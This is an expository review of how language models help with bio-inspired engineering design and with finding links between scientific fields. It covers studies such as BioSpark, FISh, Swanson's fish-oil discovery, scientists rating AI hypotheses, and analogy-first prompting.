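These results suggest that resemblance to training text is a bigger concern than copied answers. Moving a gap in a grid should not affect a solver who understands the rule, but it lowered the scores of all three GPT models. Engineering problems seldom come in a layout found in a model's training text, so scores on altered problems are a better guide to how the model would handle them.

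## Biology as a source of engineering ideas

Plants and animals have to grip, filter, carry loads and absorb impacts, and engineers have long copied how they do it. *Bio-Inspired Design*, a review by Fu, Moreno and colleagues (2014), lists barbed wire and the Wright brothers' glider among the results. Far analogies from biology are hard to draw, because an engineering problem and the organism that could help with it often share little besides a function. Few people have read text from both fields, but a language model has at least been trained on both.

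### Two vocabularies for one function

An engineer who needs a fastener might search for "reversible attachment", while a botanist describing how burdock attaches itself is more likely to write about epizoochory, the spread of seeds on the outside of animals. Willocx and Duflou (2023), in *Free-text inspiration search for systematic bio-inspiration support of engineering design*, explain that most engineers lack the background to find, sift and understand the relevant biology. *BioSpark* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work estimating that it takes about three hours of searching to find each useful article.

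Researchers first tried to organize biological knowledge for engineers by hand. The website AskNature sorts descriptions of organisms by function, such as managing impact. Other databases store a detailed model of how each organism works, but building one model takes 40 to 100 hours, and one such database holds only 42 models.

Biological ideas can be hard to find and apply even when they are well described. According to Fu and colleagues, visitors to AskNature tended to type in keywords, as in a web search, instead of using its categories, which brings back the problem of vocabulary. Designers who used a different tool, which searches biology texts, fixated on particular words in the passages it found and had trouble applying the biology to their own problem.

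### Whether biology beats other distant fields

Keshwani and Casakin (2024), in *Comparing Analogy-Based Methods*, gave a common household problem to 26 pairs of design students in India, all with engineering degrees. Many Indian homes store water in an underground tank, or sump, which collects dirt and insects and is hard to clean. Each pair had 40 minutes to sketch solutions and could draw on three sources of analogy: a pitcher plant, which traps and digests insects; a backhoe loader, which digs; and a vacuum cleaner.

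One of the researchers scored each idea's novelty from 0 to 7 by comparing how it worked with existing products.

| Source | Distance from the problem | Ideas | Share of ideas | Share of total novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitcher plant | Biology | 62 | 45.5% | 47% |
| Backhoe loader | Another branch of engineering | 40 | 29.4% | 32.4% |
| Vacuum cleaner | Same field | 34 | 25% | 20.6% |

The researchers had expected the plant to be the least popular source, but it was the most popular. Ideas from the plant were significantly more novel than ideas from the vacuum cleaner (p = 0.012, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 80 trials). Keshwani and Casakin found no significant difference in novelty between the plant and the loader (p = 0.088) or the loader and the vacuum cleaner (p = 0.084).

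The last two columns of the table suggest that the plant's advantage came mostly from the number of ideas it prompted. Dividing the share of novelty by the share of ideas gives 1.03 for the plant, 1.10 for the loader and 0.82 for the vacuum cleaner, so the plant's ideas were on average no more novel than the loader's.

The experiment used only one source per field, so it compares a pitcher plant with a digger more than it compares biology with engineering. The pitcher plant also traps insects, which suits it to a problem that mentions them. Keshwani's earlier study, which used three other problems, gave consistent results. Sources from outside the problem's own field seem to help, but there is little evidence that biology is better than other distant fields.

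### People and models given the same random source

Liu and colleagues at Princeton tested distant sources on both people and language models. They asked 140 people to invent a new feature for each of ten everyday products, including a backpack, a car and a chef's knife. Half received a random source for each product, such as a cactus, an octopus, a symphony orchestra or a pickle, and had to describe a property of the source and turn it into a feature of the product. The other half received no source and had to start from something the product's users need but don't have.

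Seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, did the same tasks. The people produced 1,400 ideas in total, and so did the models. Since writing style could reveal who had produced an idea, o3 rewrote each of the 2,800 ideas as one or two plain sentences that left out the source. About 1,000 other people then rated the ideas from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility, usefulness and whether they deserved investment.

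A random source raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93. The models were more original than people under both sets of instructions, with o3 reaching 3.83 and Claude Sonnet 4 reaching 3.76 when given a source. But averaged across all seven models, ideas scored slightly higher without a source.

The results varied with the distance between the two concepts, which the average does not show. To measure this distance, the researchers took up to 50 sentences from the Wikipedia article on each concept, used a language model to turn every sentence into a vector, and compared how the two sets of vectors were spread out. Sneakers and a sofa are close by this kind of measure, and both people and models proposed more cushioning for that pair. A car and an octopus are far apart, and for that pair a person proposed a car with tentacles, while o3 proposed a car that parks itself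 on steep walls.

Originality rose with distance for people and models. For o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, the benefit of a source appeared only when the researchers dropped the closer pairs:

| Pairs included | Gain in originality from a source (o3 and Claude Sonnet 4) |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Most distant half | 0.12 |
| Most distant tenth | 0.24 |

These are small gains on a five-point scale. One explanation is that the models already draw on many fields without being told to, so the instruction adds little. The researchers could not test this, because they saw only the finished ideas.

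People and models also used the sources differently. Asked to improve a car with a pickle, many people proposed green, bumpy paint, while a model proposed tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches and prevent rust. Given a cactus, people proposed thorns to deter thieves, and a model proposed a way to harvest water. The first author scored all 1,400 ideas that had a source on a scale from 1 (copies only appearance) to 5 (copies only a mechanism or form of organisation). The models' ideas clustered near the top of the scale and people's near the bottom.

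Among people's ideas, each extra point on this scale was associated with a 0.21-point rise in usefulness. Among the models' ideas, usefulness rose by only 0.06 per point, and feasibility fell by 0.15. The most original tenth of people's ideas with a source, which included a desk that smells of vinegar and leaks juice, were 0.81 points less useful than the models' most original tenth, probably because of shallow copying.

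Liu and colleagues suggest that people think first of how a pickle looks and tastes because they have handled pickles, whereas a model has mostly read about how pickling works. The difference probably isn't just that people made less effort, since models told to answer like a lazy person still transferred mechanisms. But models told to answer like an artist attentive to appearance proposed pickle-green cars, as people had, so the difference may lie partly in how each group understood the task.

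One person who knew the hypothesis scored appearance and mechanism. The ratings came from members of the public, who can judge whether a backpack sounds useful but not whether it would work. The experiment also supplied the source of every analogy, so it can't show whether a model asked to improve a backpack would think of a cactus on its own.

### From a problem statement to an organism to a design

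Systems for bio-inspired design have to find the organism as well. The earliest one to use a large language model skipped the search and had the model write everything. Zhu, Zhang and Luo (2022), in *Generative Pre-Trained Transformers for Biologically Inspired Design*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on 221 inventions from AskNature. It worked in four stages, which they tried out on a real project to design a flying car:

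1. An engineer describes the problem. Here, a car that has to both drive and fly becomes too heavy.
2. The model writes a paragraph about an organism, such as the light skeleton of a pterosaur, an extinct flying reptile.
3. It writes a second paragraph that turns the biology into a design.
4. Two further fine-tuned models judge whether the design addresses the problem and whether it uses the biology.

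With a full problem statement, 76% of the designs passed both tests. The second test was easier to pass than it sounds, because the unsuitable designs used to train it contained no biology. The model therefore learned to detect whether biology was present, not whether the analogy made sense. One design that reached the engineers explained that dragonflies have long, thin wings, then gave the car short, broad wings "similar to fruit flies and dragonflies".

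Nine engineers from the project rated six of the designs. They rated designs from short prompts such as "flying car" as more novel but less feasible than two real inventions from AskNature. A full problem statement produced more feasible but less novel designs. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that one project team is too small a sample for firm conclusions.

The team chose to develop the pterosaur design. GPT-3 described a vehicle weighing about 35 pounds (16 kilograms) with a 930cc marine engine, but the engine alone would probably weigh more than that. The designers kept the body shape and light skeleton, and added their own idea of a wing that folds like a pterosaur's.

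Willocx and Duflou's system, FISh, leaves the biology to published papers and translates only the question. It rests on word vectors, which place words used in similar contexts near one another. The researchers trained one set of vectors on 161,342 biology papers and another on a similar amount of text from American patents. The two sets arrange many of the same words differently, so they looked for a rotation W that lines them up:

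W × (engineering vector of a word) ≈ biological vector of the same word

To find W, they used the 1,500 most common English words, assuming that these mean much the same in both fields. When they fitted W on four fifths of the words and tested it on the rest, 89% of those landed close to their counterparts.

An engineer can then type "reversible attachment surface" without knowing the biologists' terms. FISh rotates the vector for that phrase into the biological set, finds the biological functions nearest to it, and returns papers about them, grouped by family of organism.

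Willocx and Duflou tested FISh by searching for the functions of well-known bio-inspired products and checking how far down the results the original organism appeared. In most cases, an engineer could have found it by looking through a reasonable number of groups. Willocx and Duflou expect engineers to get through 10 to 15 quickly. The test is fairly easy, because biologists writing about an organism that has already inspired a famous product may well mention the product. In an earlier comparison, FISh found every strategy that a biologist and AskNature had suggested, but the designer overlooked some of them on first reading because there were too many papers.

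More recently, Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based cross-domain knowledge retrieval augmented generation method…*, built a system that combines a language model with a knowledge graph covering biology and engineering. A knowledge graph is a network of things joined by labelled relations. Such a graph could link burdock to hooks, hooks to gripping, and gripping to fasteners. The model breaks a problem into parts, and the system follows connections through the graph to find biological principles that might apply. The model then drafts designs from those principles and revises them after a designer comments.

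Cui and colleagues used the method to develop a wastewater treatment system and report that it was more creative and more feasible than a conventional design. Gains on both measures would be unusual, since feasibility and originality were strongly negatively correlated in the Princeton ratings (−0.74). But a single comparison with conventional engineering can't separate the contributions of the graph, the language model and the designer's comments.

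Kang, Hong and colleagues (2025) report the most informative test with users, on a later version of *BioSpark*. The system starts from AskNature examples and has GPT-4 place each organism on the tree of life, which classifies species into families, orders and larger groups. It then prompts GPT-4 for organisms from branches with few examples. A user who saves an organism receives two short suggestions for applying it to the problem, and can ask for its advantages and drawbacks.

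Twelve people, about half of them professional designers of digital products, spent 20 minutes with BioSpark on one problem and 20 minutes with AskNature and ChatGPT on another. The problems were to design a bike rack for cars and a wheelchair that climbs stairs. Two judges scored the ideas without knowing which tools the participants had used.

| Average | AskNature and ChatGPT | BioSpark |
|---|---|---|
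| Ideas per person | 5.5 | 10.3 |
| Species used per person | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| Novelty | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| Value | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Feasibility | 6.8 | 5.7 |

People used more species with BioSpark, but they also had more ideas, and the ratio was about 0.8 species per idea with either set of tools. The large gains in novelty and value probably came more from the suggestions, which supplied much of what was needed to apply an organism to the problem, than from the additional species. Feasibility fell, as it did for the bolder ideas in the other studies.

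### Analogies that change the problem

An analogy can also show a designer that the real problem differs from the one they set out to solve. *Fluid Transformers and Creative Analogies* (Ding, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) studied this using social and business problems instead of biology. GPT-3 received a description of each problem's stakeholder, context, goal and obstacle, and wrote a matching problem from another area. For travel agencies that couldn't find staff after the pandemic, one analogy was about a farmer who couldn't afford pesticide. This led a participant to realise that the agencies' real problem might be a lack of money to pay staff.

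The researchers generated 480 analogies with GPT-3 and gave 108 of them to 110 people who were trying to restate the problems. The median rating for helpfulness was 4 out of 5, and about 80% of the analogies led to a visible change in how someone described the problem. These figures slightly overstate GPT-3's performance, because the analogies came from its best prompt and the researchers had removed duplicates and other unusable answers. The researchers' guesses about which analogies would be useful did not predict the ratings, so filtering analogies before anyone has tried them may discard good ones.

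Reviewers marked up to about 25% of the analogies from GPT-3, a model now several generations old, as potentially harmful. Roughly four fifths of those described situations that might upset someone, such as poverty or a difficult birth, but were not biased or abusive.

### The same few organisms

Gecko feet and lotus leaves appear often in writing about bio-inspired design. Willocx and Duflou cite a 2022 review which found that most bio-inspired products draw on a small number of well-publicised organisms. Language models could make this worse, because they recall common facts best and more has been written about the famous organisms.

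Two of the studies above come close to measuring whether they do. Zhu and colleagues sorted the organisms in GPT-3's ideas for the flying car into broad groups and found that more than half were birds, with insects next. Both fly, so this shows a preference for the obvious, but on only one problem. Kang and colleagues counted the different species that the 2023 version of BioSpark named as it generated ideas for five problems. It named about 100 species in its first 200 ideas and only about 100 more in the nearly 600 that followed, even though the system was steering GPT-4 towards neglected branches of the tree of life.

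Neither study recorded how often a model suggests the same few famous organisms for different problems, or compared a model with people in this respect. A direct test would give several models hundreds of unrelated problems and calculate the share of answers that use the ten organisms named most often.

### A cactus on a hiker's back

The cactus idea from the Princeton experiment illustrates all four steps, from knowing the two fields to checking the link. The problem is to supply a hiker with drinking water where there are no streams.

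Some cacti collect water on their spines, mainly from fog and dew. The spines' conical shape drives droplets from the tip towards the base, where the plant absorbs and stores the water.

An engineer needs to know what a design must do and the conditions it will face. A person walking in warm weather needs roughly half a litre of water an hour. A backpack is warm on one side, gets dirty and has to survive rough handling.

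In the linking step, the spines become tiny cones on the outside of the pack, the base of each spine becomes a channel, and the storage tissue becomes a bottle. The cones catch water, the water runs inwards through the channels, and the bottle keeps it. The relations carry over in order, so this is a good analogy by the standards of structure-mapping theory.

The mapping doesn't include any quantities, so it can be sound even if the backpack is useless, and the design still has to be checked. Suppose the hiker walks at 5 kilometres an hour through fairly thick fog, which holds about 0.2 grams of liquid water per cubic metre. The pack has a quarter of a square metre of cones, which catch one droplet in ten.

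water per hour = 5,000 m × 0.25 m² × 0.2 g/m³ × 0.1 = 25 g

That is less than two tablespoons, a twentieth of what the hiker needs, even if the hiker's body doesn't shield the pack from the oncoming air. A cactus gets enough water because it stands in the fog for as long as it lasts and loses very little. The analogy works much better for a large net on a foggy hillside, which can also stay in place until the fog clears.

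The model in the Princeton experiment proposed "condensation fins", which would take water vapour from clear air. The air contains plenty of vapour, but it condenses only on a surface colder than the dew point, about 9 °C on a 20 °C day with 50% humidity. Condensing half a litre an hour would also release about 340 watts of heat that the pack would have to get rid of. The fins would therefore need refrigeration, whereas a design that only caught water would collect too little. A current model could probably do both calculations if asked, so failures of scale like this one are the easiest to detect.

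Materials are harder to check without a physical test. Sweat, dust and sunscreen would coat the cones, and water doesn't move along a greasy surface as it does along a clean one. The plant also keeps growing new spines, but the pack can't regrow its cones. The BioSpark paper describes a similar case, a bike rack with a slippery gel coating that copies snail mucus. When asked about frost and rain, the system suggested gels that withstand repeated freezing. It also listed difficulty of cleaning as a drawback. These concerns are worth raising, but resolving them would require testing the coating on a real rack.

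A design that passes the other two checks can still fail because it is too hard to manufacture. A factory would have to mould many thousands of fine, sharp cones onto flexible fabric and remove them from the mould without breaking the tips. Sharp cones would also catch on clothes and prick anyone who lifted the pack. Blunter, softer cones would be cheaper and safer, but they might not move the droplets.

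## Whether models find links between fields without being pointed to them

The design systems in the previous section all began with someone looking to biology for help. Finding a link that nobody has asked for is harder, and a person found the best-known example before language models existed.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed a medical treatment after reading two sets of papers that did not cite each other. One set was about fish oil in the diet. The other was about Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up. The argument has three parts:

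| Step | Claim | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | Fish oil makes blood less viscous, platelets less likely to clump and blood vessels less likely to constrict | Papers on fish oil |
| B to C | Patients with Raynaud's tend to have thicker blood, stickier platelets and vessels that constrict too easily | Papers on Raynaud's |
| A to C | Fish oil may help patients with Raynaud's | Nowhere |

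In a typical result of the first kind, von Schacky and Weber found that a fatty acid in fish oil makes platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, less responsive. Anyone could have looked up either half of the argument. Swanson called such links "undiscovered public knowledge".

*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a double-blind trial in which 32 patients took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients without an underlying disease, but not for those with one. This is modest support from a small trial.

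Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's is a chain of causes, like the one from burdock to terry cloth. It is not an analogy, because the two don't have matching parts. But it is hard to find for the same reason as a far analogy. Someone who starts from cold fingers has to think first of blood, and then of everything that affects blood, including food.

Researchers can't use this example to test current models, which have read about Swanson many times.

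### Patel's question and the replies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a similar case to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on his podcast in 2023. Patel asked why models that had memorised nearly everything people have written had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. He said a fairly intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and would see a cure. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes him in *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025).

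According to the writer Noah Carl, Amodei replied that he wasn't sure, but that scaling (larger models with more data and computing power) would change this. The blogger at Marginal Revolution joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked them, but was less confident of that by 2025. Others pointed out that people miss connections too. Millions of people must have seen accurate maps of the world without thinking of continental drift.

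Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, was more pessimistic in 2025. According to Slashdot's summary, he argued that developers had built "overly compliant helpers" that fill in the gaps between known facts, whereas a breakthrough requires questioning claims in the training data.

The essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), blamed two missing abilities. A model's parameters don't change once its developer releases it, so it can't learn from its own work. It also thinks only when someone gives it a task, whereas people's minds wander and sometimes join two old memories. Gwern proposed giving models something similar, a loop that runs in the background:

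1. A program picks two concepts at random from a store of facts.
2. One model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. A second model, the critic, scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds high-scoring results to the store, where it may pick them again.

The loop can find a three-part link by combining two ideas at a time. For example, it could connect fish oil to thinner blood, store the result, and later connect that result to Raynaud's syndrome. This works only if the critic rates the first pair as interesting on its own.

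Gwern guessed that the search might take up to 20 times as much computing as users' requests, because nearly all pairs yield nothing useful. Sean Goedecke, a software developer who has tried to build such a loop, also thinks the idea is good but did not find it easy to implement.

The premise that Patel and Gwern shared is now out of date. By late 2026 models had solved well-known open problems in mathematics, and they had carried methods between fields in cases such as BootLoops. Amodei's prediction has held up well, though models have changed in more ways than size. But mathematicians already knew that the mathematical problems were important, so solving them doesn't show that a model would notice a link nobody was looking for. Gwern's point about learning still mostly holds. The August review *Quo Vadis?* (2026) lists the inability to keep learning reliably after release among the general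 limits of current models.

### Why next-token training favours common combinations

Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people wrote. Suppose that 1,000 passages in a corpus discuss ways to relieve Raynaud's. Of these, 700 recommend keeping warm, 299 recommend a drug and one recommends fish oil. If q is the share of passages that give each answer and p is the probability the model gives it, the average loss is

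loss = −Σ q log p

This is lowest when p equals q for every answer, so the ideal model gives fish oil a probability of 0.001. Someone who asked it for a treatment in ten separate conversations would have about a 1% chance of seeing fish oil at least once. Before Swanson, q was zero, so these passages would have pushed the model's probability towards zero. The model could then suggest fish oil only by generalising from other text.

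A language model's probabilities measure how often people have written something, which is a poor guide to whether an unwritten idea is good. Later training to please users may narrow its answers further.

Writing out intermediate steps can help. Suppose the model mentions thick blood in 20% of its answers about Raynaud's, and mentions fish oil in 10% of those answers. The probability that it reaches fish oil through thick blood is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which is 20 times as high as 0.001. This may be one reason why models trained to reason before answering produce more varied ideas.

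### What thousands of scientists made of models' hypotheses

The largest test of those ideas comes from Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted before formal publication) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used a model to extract each paper's puzzle, background facts and hypotheses. They then gave 26 other models only the puzzle and background, and the models proposed as many hypotheses as the paper had.

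Each author received the five most dissimilar hypotheses for their own paper and rated each one from 1 to 9 on its novelty, its feasibility, its probability of being true and how willing they were to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 provided the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

Models that answer without reasoning first tended to propose similar hypotheses, even across developers. Reasoning models covered a wider range, and Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in diversity between their hypotheses and those of the human authors. This qualifies the claim that all models produce similar ideas, at least for the models that developers now promote most.

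People proposed null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent, in only 0.8% of papers, but every model did so far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where people had proposed one, none of the models did. Giving models the paper's introduction or access to web search didn't close the gap.

Models rarely propose findings of no effect. One likely reason is that journals rarely publish such findings, so the corpus contains few of them. Training models to be agreeable doesn't seem to be the only cause, because models without that training did not consistently propose more findings of no effect. This matters for borrowing between fields, where much of the work is predicting which effects will not carry over.

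The ratings also give some evidence that a shortage of training text is not the main reason for the models' weak ideas. The models' hypotheses scored lowest in social science, yet a sample of a public training corpus covered the vocabulary of the social science puzzles better than that of the biology or chemistry puzzles. However, vocabulary is only a crude measure of coverage.

The study does not directly test whether models find links between fields, since each model worked on a puzzle that a scientist had already framed. Bao and colleagues also used a single round of generation, and the scientists knew the ideas came from AI.

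### Models as critics

Gwern's loop assumes that judging an idea is easier than having one. Bao and colleagues tested this by asking three models to rate the same hypotheses the scientists rated. The correlation between a model's ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. The models scored nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the scientists gave weak ones low scores.

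Two of the models also scored AI hypotheses and the authors' own for novelty. On average, DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses 6.67 and the authors' 4.36. A loop that used a critic like these models would fill its store with mediocre ideas and then combine them.

Training can improve a model's ability to judge hypotheses. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the scientists' preferences, and in biology it picked, 69% of the time, the hypothesis that a scientist had rated as more novel. Reviewers at scientific conferences agree 61% of the time on which of two papers is better. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only rough.

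The scientists were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own work, and they gave more weight to the probability that an idea was true than to its novelty. Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to pursue the AI's ideas, even when both groups rated the ideas equally highly. An expert panel with these biases might well have rejected the fish oil idea.

### Ideas for pairs of researchers

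*Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) describes SciMuse, a system that starts from two scientists' work instead of a puzzle and proposes joint projects for them. Gu and Krenn built a network of 123,128 scientific concepts and linked two concepts whenever both appeared in the title or abstract of one of 58 million papers. The network has about 168 million of 7.6 billion possible links, so about 98% of concept pairs never appeared together in those titles and abstracts. Few of these pairs are worth combining, and choosing among them is the hard part.

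SciMuse gave GPT-4 the recent paper titles of two researchers, sometimes with a pair of concepts from the network, and asked for a surprising project. It also told the model to criticise and revise its suggestions before choosing one. At Germany's Max Planck Society, 110 research group leaders rated 4,451 ideas from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). Each idea paired the rater with an unnamed colleague.

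| What GPT-4 received besides paper titles | Average rating | Ideas rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts that a program expected to attract citations together | 2.35 | 23.3% |
| Two random concepts | 2.45 | 25.2% |
| Nothing | 2.41 | 26.2% |

Overall, 24.9% of the ideas scored 4 or 5, but the most common rating was 1. The network didn't improve the ideas, and concept pairs expected to attract citations did slightly worse than random ones.

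In a later addition to the study, seven PhD students wrote 148 ideas from similar information, with ten minutes per idea and no internet. Six group leaders rated 29.1% of the students' ideas at 4 or 5, compared with 25.0% for GPT-4 and 32.5% for GPT-5.2. The differences are within the margin of error, so the comparison shows only that the models were not obviously worse than students working under a time limit.

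Ratings fell as the two researchers' fields grew further apart. Distant links may be worse, but the rater was always one of the two researchers, so a more distant partner also took the idea further from the rater's own interests. Gu and Krenn can't separate these explanations. Interest ratings also don't measure whether an idea is true, and SciMuse selected the two fields to connect before the model began.

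Marwitz and colleagues published similar work in materials science in 2026, according to 3DMM2O, a German research cluster. They built a network from more than 200,000 abstracts and trained a model to predict which concepts scientists would combine next. Experts found a significant share of the suggestions interesting, but the network covers a single field.

### Searching for combinations that nobody is likely to propose

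A system that predicts what scientists will do next will mostly suggest what they would have done anyway. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) therefore score each combination of ideas separately for whether it makes sense and for whether anyone is likely to think of it. They tested this on 16,068 papers about language models.

First, a language model summarises each paper's methods and splits the summary into short statements of a technique and its purpose. A program then groups similar statements across papers into 273 "idea atoms". An average paper contains 3.4 of them.

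The second step scores coherence, C. A small model learns to predict the next atom in a paper from the atoms before it, in random order. For a set S of n atoms,

C(S) = (1/n) × Σ log p(atom | earlier atoms)

This is next-token training with ideas in place of words, so the score favours common combinations for the reason given above.

The third step corrects for that by scoring availability, A. For each of 39,791 authors, the researchers hid some of the atoms the author had used and trained a second model to match the hidden atoms to the rest of that author's work. The model can then estimate how close any new combination S is to each author's experience. A(S) is the median closeness among the authors who match S best, which keeps one very prolific author from making an idea look available to a whole community. Unavailability is U(S) = −A(S).

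The last step ranks every combination of three atoms by

F(S) = (1 − β) × z_C(S) + β × z_U(S)

Here z_C and z_U show how many standard deviations a combination lies above the average on each score, and β sets how strongly the search avoids familiar combinations. For example, a familiar combination might have z_C = 2.5 and z_U = −0.5, and a stranger one z_C = 1 and z_U = 2. When β is 0, the familiar one scores higher, 2.5 to 1. Raising β to 0.7 puts the stranger one ahead, 1.7 to 0.4. A language model then writes up the highest-scoring combinations as research proposals.

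To test the scores, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025, which gave 191 atoms and 1,143,135 possible combinations of three. They then checked how many of the combinations in 2025 papers were among the 10,000 that the method ranked highest. The 2025 papers contained 2,424 combinations, of which 1,411 were strictly novel, meaning that no earlier paper in the collection had contained all three atoms.

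| β | All 2025 combinations found | Compared with chance | Strictly novel ones found | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 35.9 times | 29 | 2.4 times |
| 0.4 | 453 | 21.4 times | 40 | 3.2 times |
| 0.6 | 31 | 1.5 times | 16 | 1.3 times |
| 0.9 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

The figure of 35.9 comes from coherence alone, and 733 of those 762 combinations had appeared before. The result relevant to discovery is 3.2 times chance, with β at 0.4, where the method found 40 of the 1,411 new combinations. The researchers generated their own proposals with β at 0.7, where the test probably recovers few papers. They argue that people may need more than a year to reach the least available ideas. This is plausible, but it also means that the test can't confirm those ideas.

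The method clearly produces varied proposals. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a collection contains. The method's 300 proposals scored 225. Claude Opus 4.7, working from the same list of atoms, scored 57 when asked 300 separate times and 198 when it wrote all 300 together and could see its earlier suggestions. Much of Claude's repetition therefore came from being asked for one proposal at a time.

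Ten people with postgraduate degrees rated the proposals. Those from the new method and those from Claude both scored 4.03 out of 5, while those from randomly chosen atoms scored 3.75. Either the language model can make a reasonable proposal out of almost any three ideas, or raters find it hard to tell good proposals from merely fluent ones. The company that funded the work sells research tools, and two of the researchers co-founded it.

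The method has not yet linked distant fields. Artiles and colleagues chose a narrow field so that they could tell what its researchers were likely to think of. They cite an estimate of about 30,000 atoms for AI research as a whole, which would give 4.5 trillion combinations of three. Their program took nearly 15 minutes to rank 3.35 million combinations, so ranking all 4.5 trillion at that speed would take almost 40 years.

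The method has a deeper problem with links between distant fields. The coherence model learns which atoms fit together from the combinations in existing papers, and an atom from botany would hardly ever share a paper with one from tailoring. A combination of burrs and coats would score high on unavailability but probably low on coherence, as nonsense would.

### Asking for the analogy first

Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, get around this by searching for matching relations, following Gentner's theory. Their method makes two requests to a language model:

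1. **Extraction.** The model lists the objects in a research problem and the relations between them, and then describes a problem in another field that shares some of those relations.
2. **Search.** The model receives the problem and the analogy, and looks for a method that the other field uses.

In one example, the problem is how an anticancer drug spreads from an implant. The model matched the implant to a leaking underground tank, the drug to the pollutant and the healthy tissue to the water supply that needs protecting. In both cases a fixed source releases something that spreads through uneven material. The search then found software that environmental engineers use to predict how pollution moves through groundwater.

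Shen and colleagues compared this with two simpler requests, one for a solution and one for a solution from another field, using 50 biomedical problems and three models. After reading the ten most relevant papers from a search, one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also judged whether each solution, including its own, was new to the problem.

| Model | New solutions, plain request | New solutions, request for another field | New solutions, analogy first |
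|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.8% | 27.2% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6% | 37.9% | 68.8% |

Asking the models for another field was not enough to make them search widely. By the Vendi score, 150 answers to that request drew on fewer than three distinct fields. The sets of ten analogies were similarly narrow, coming from about two domains. Asking for the analogy first roughly doubled the number of distinct fields in the answers and raised the number of different solutions from about 8 to about 16.

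Four biomedical researchers compared pairs of solutions and found the analogical one more novel 78% of the time. But they considered 67% of the analogical solutions reasonable, compared with 86% of those from the simpler request for another field. They often disagreed about which analogical solutions were reasonable, so the 67% is uncertain.

The researchers also had a coding agent build one solution for each of four problems.

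| Problem | Field of the analogy | Borrowed method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how individual cells respond to a drug | Economics | Treat the population as a mixture of distinct groups | Error in the predicted spread of responses fell from 1.65 to 0.13 when combined with an existing model |
| Finding which cells signal to one another | Telecommunications | Compare each signal with the background noise | Best of 15 methods on one of two measures |
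| Separating signals that pass between the halves of a mouse's brain | Communication networks | A test for cause and effect in data over time | About as good as the published method |
| Predicting the properties of short strands of genetic material | Chess | Value each piece by its position on the board | Beat a comparable simple model on 11 of 12 tests |

These are real gains, which makes this study stronger than those that only collect ratings. But the researchers had already identified the weakness of existing methods in each problem they posed. In the first, for example, they explained that models predicted only the average response and missed the differences between cells. A statistician who read that might well suggest a mixture model without thinking of economics, because mixture models are common in many fields, including biology. The chess example is the most convincing because few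 biologists would look there.

The team also built only one promising solution per problem, so the results don't show how often the method's suggestions work. For these four cases, they used a search tool that cites its sources, because the ordinary models sometimes made up papers and code.

### What breadth is worth

*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) makes the optimistic case that AI could test old mathematical frameworks against current problems far more exhaustively than any person. It argues that science often stays with a method because people have invested careers in it. At the Stanford method's price of about two cents per problem, matching a million pairs of frameworks and problems would cost about $20,000, less than a year's salary for one researcher.

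The same paper also argues that AI doesn't inherit the mechanisms that lock people into a method. The evidence for this is weaker. Models have no careers to protect, but they learn from the text those people wrote, and in the language-model study the research drifted back to a popular subject. Only two of the ten ideas Claude proposed were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. After an automated system refined the ideas and ran experiments on them, eight of the ten final reports were about interpretability.

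Sceptics doubt that combining what is already known is enough. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) leaves open whether AI can produce a conceptual revolution such as Darwin's or Einstein's. It warns that systems built to work within existing frameworks could produce many small results while real shifts become rarer. Consistent with this worry, Bao and colleagues found in a study of 39 million papers that the share of abstracts in medicine and social science reporting no null result rose after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that research in medicine covered a narrower range. The timing doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

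Even if Wolf and other sceptics are right about scientific revolutions, their argument doesn't rule out useful links between fields. Swanson and de Mestral both connected known facts, and de Mestral didn't need a new theory of friction to do it.

The more immediate obstacle is telling real links from false ones. Suppose that one in every 1,000 suggested links is real, and that a critic accepts 90% of the real links and 10% of the false ones. Out of 100,000 suggestions, it would accept 90 real links and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred accepted links would be real. Doubling the number of suggestions would not change that proportion. If the critic accepted only 1% of the false links, the proportion would rise to about one in twelve.

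How much this matters depends on how much work a test takes. A coding agent can try a method from economics on existing cell data, and a failure wastes little more than computing time. Testing fish oil, by contrast, took a trial with 32 patients, 12 capsules a day each and a control group.

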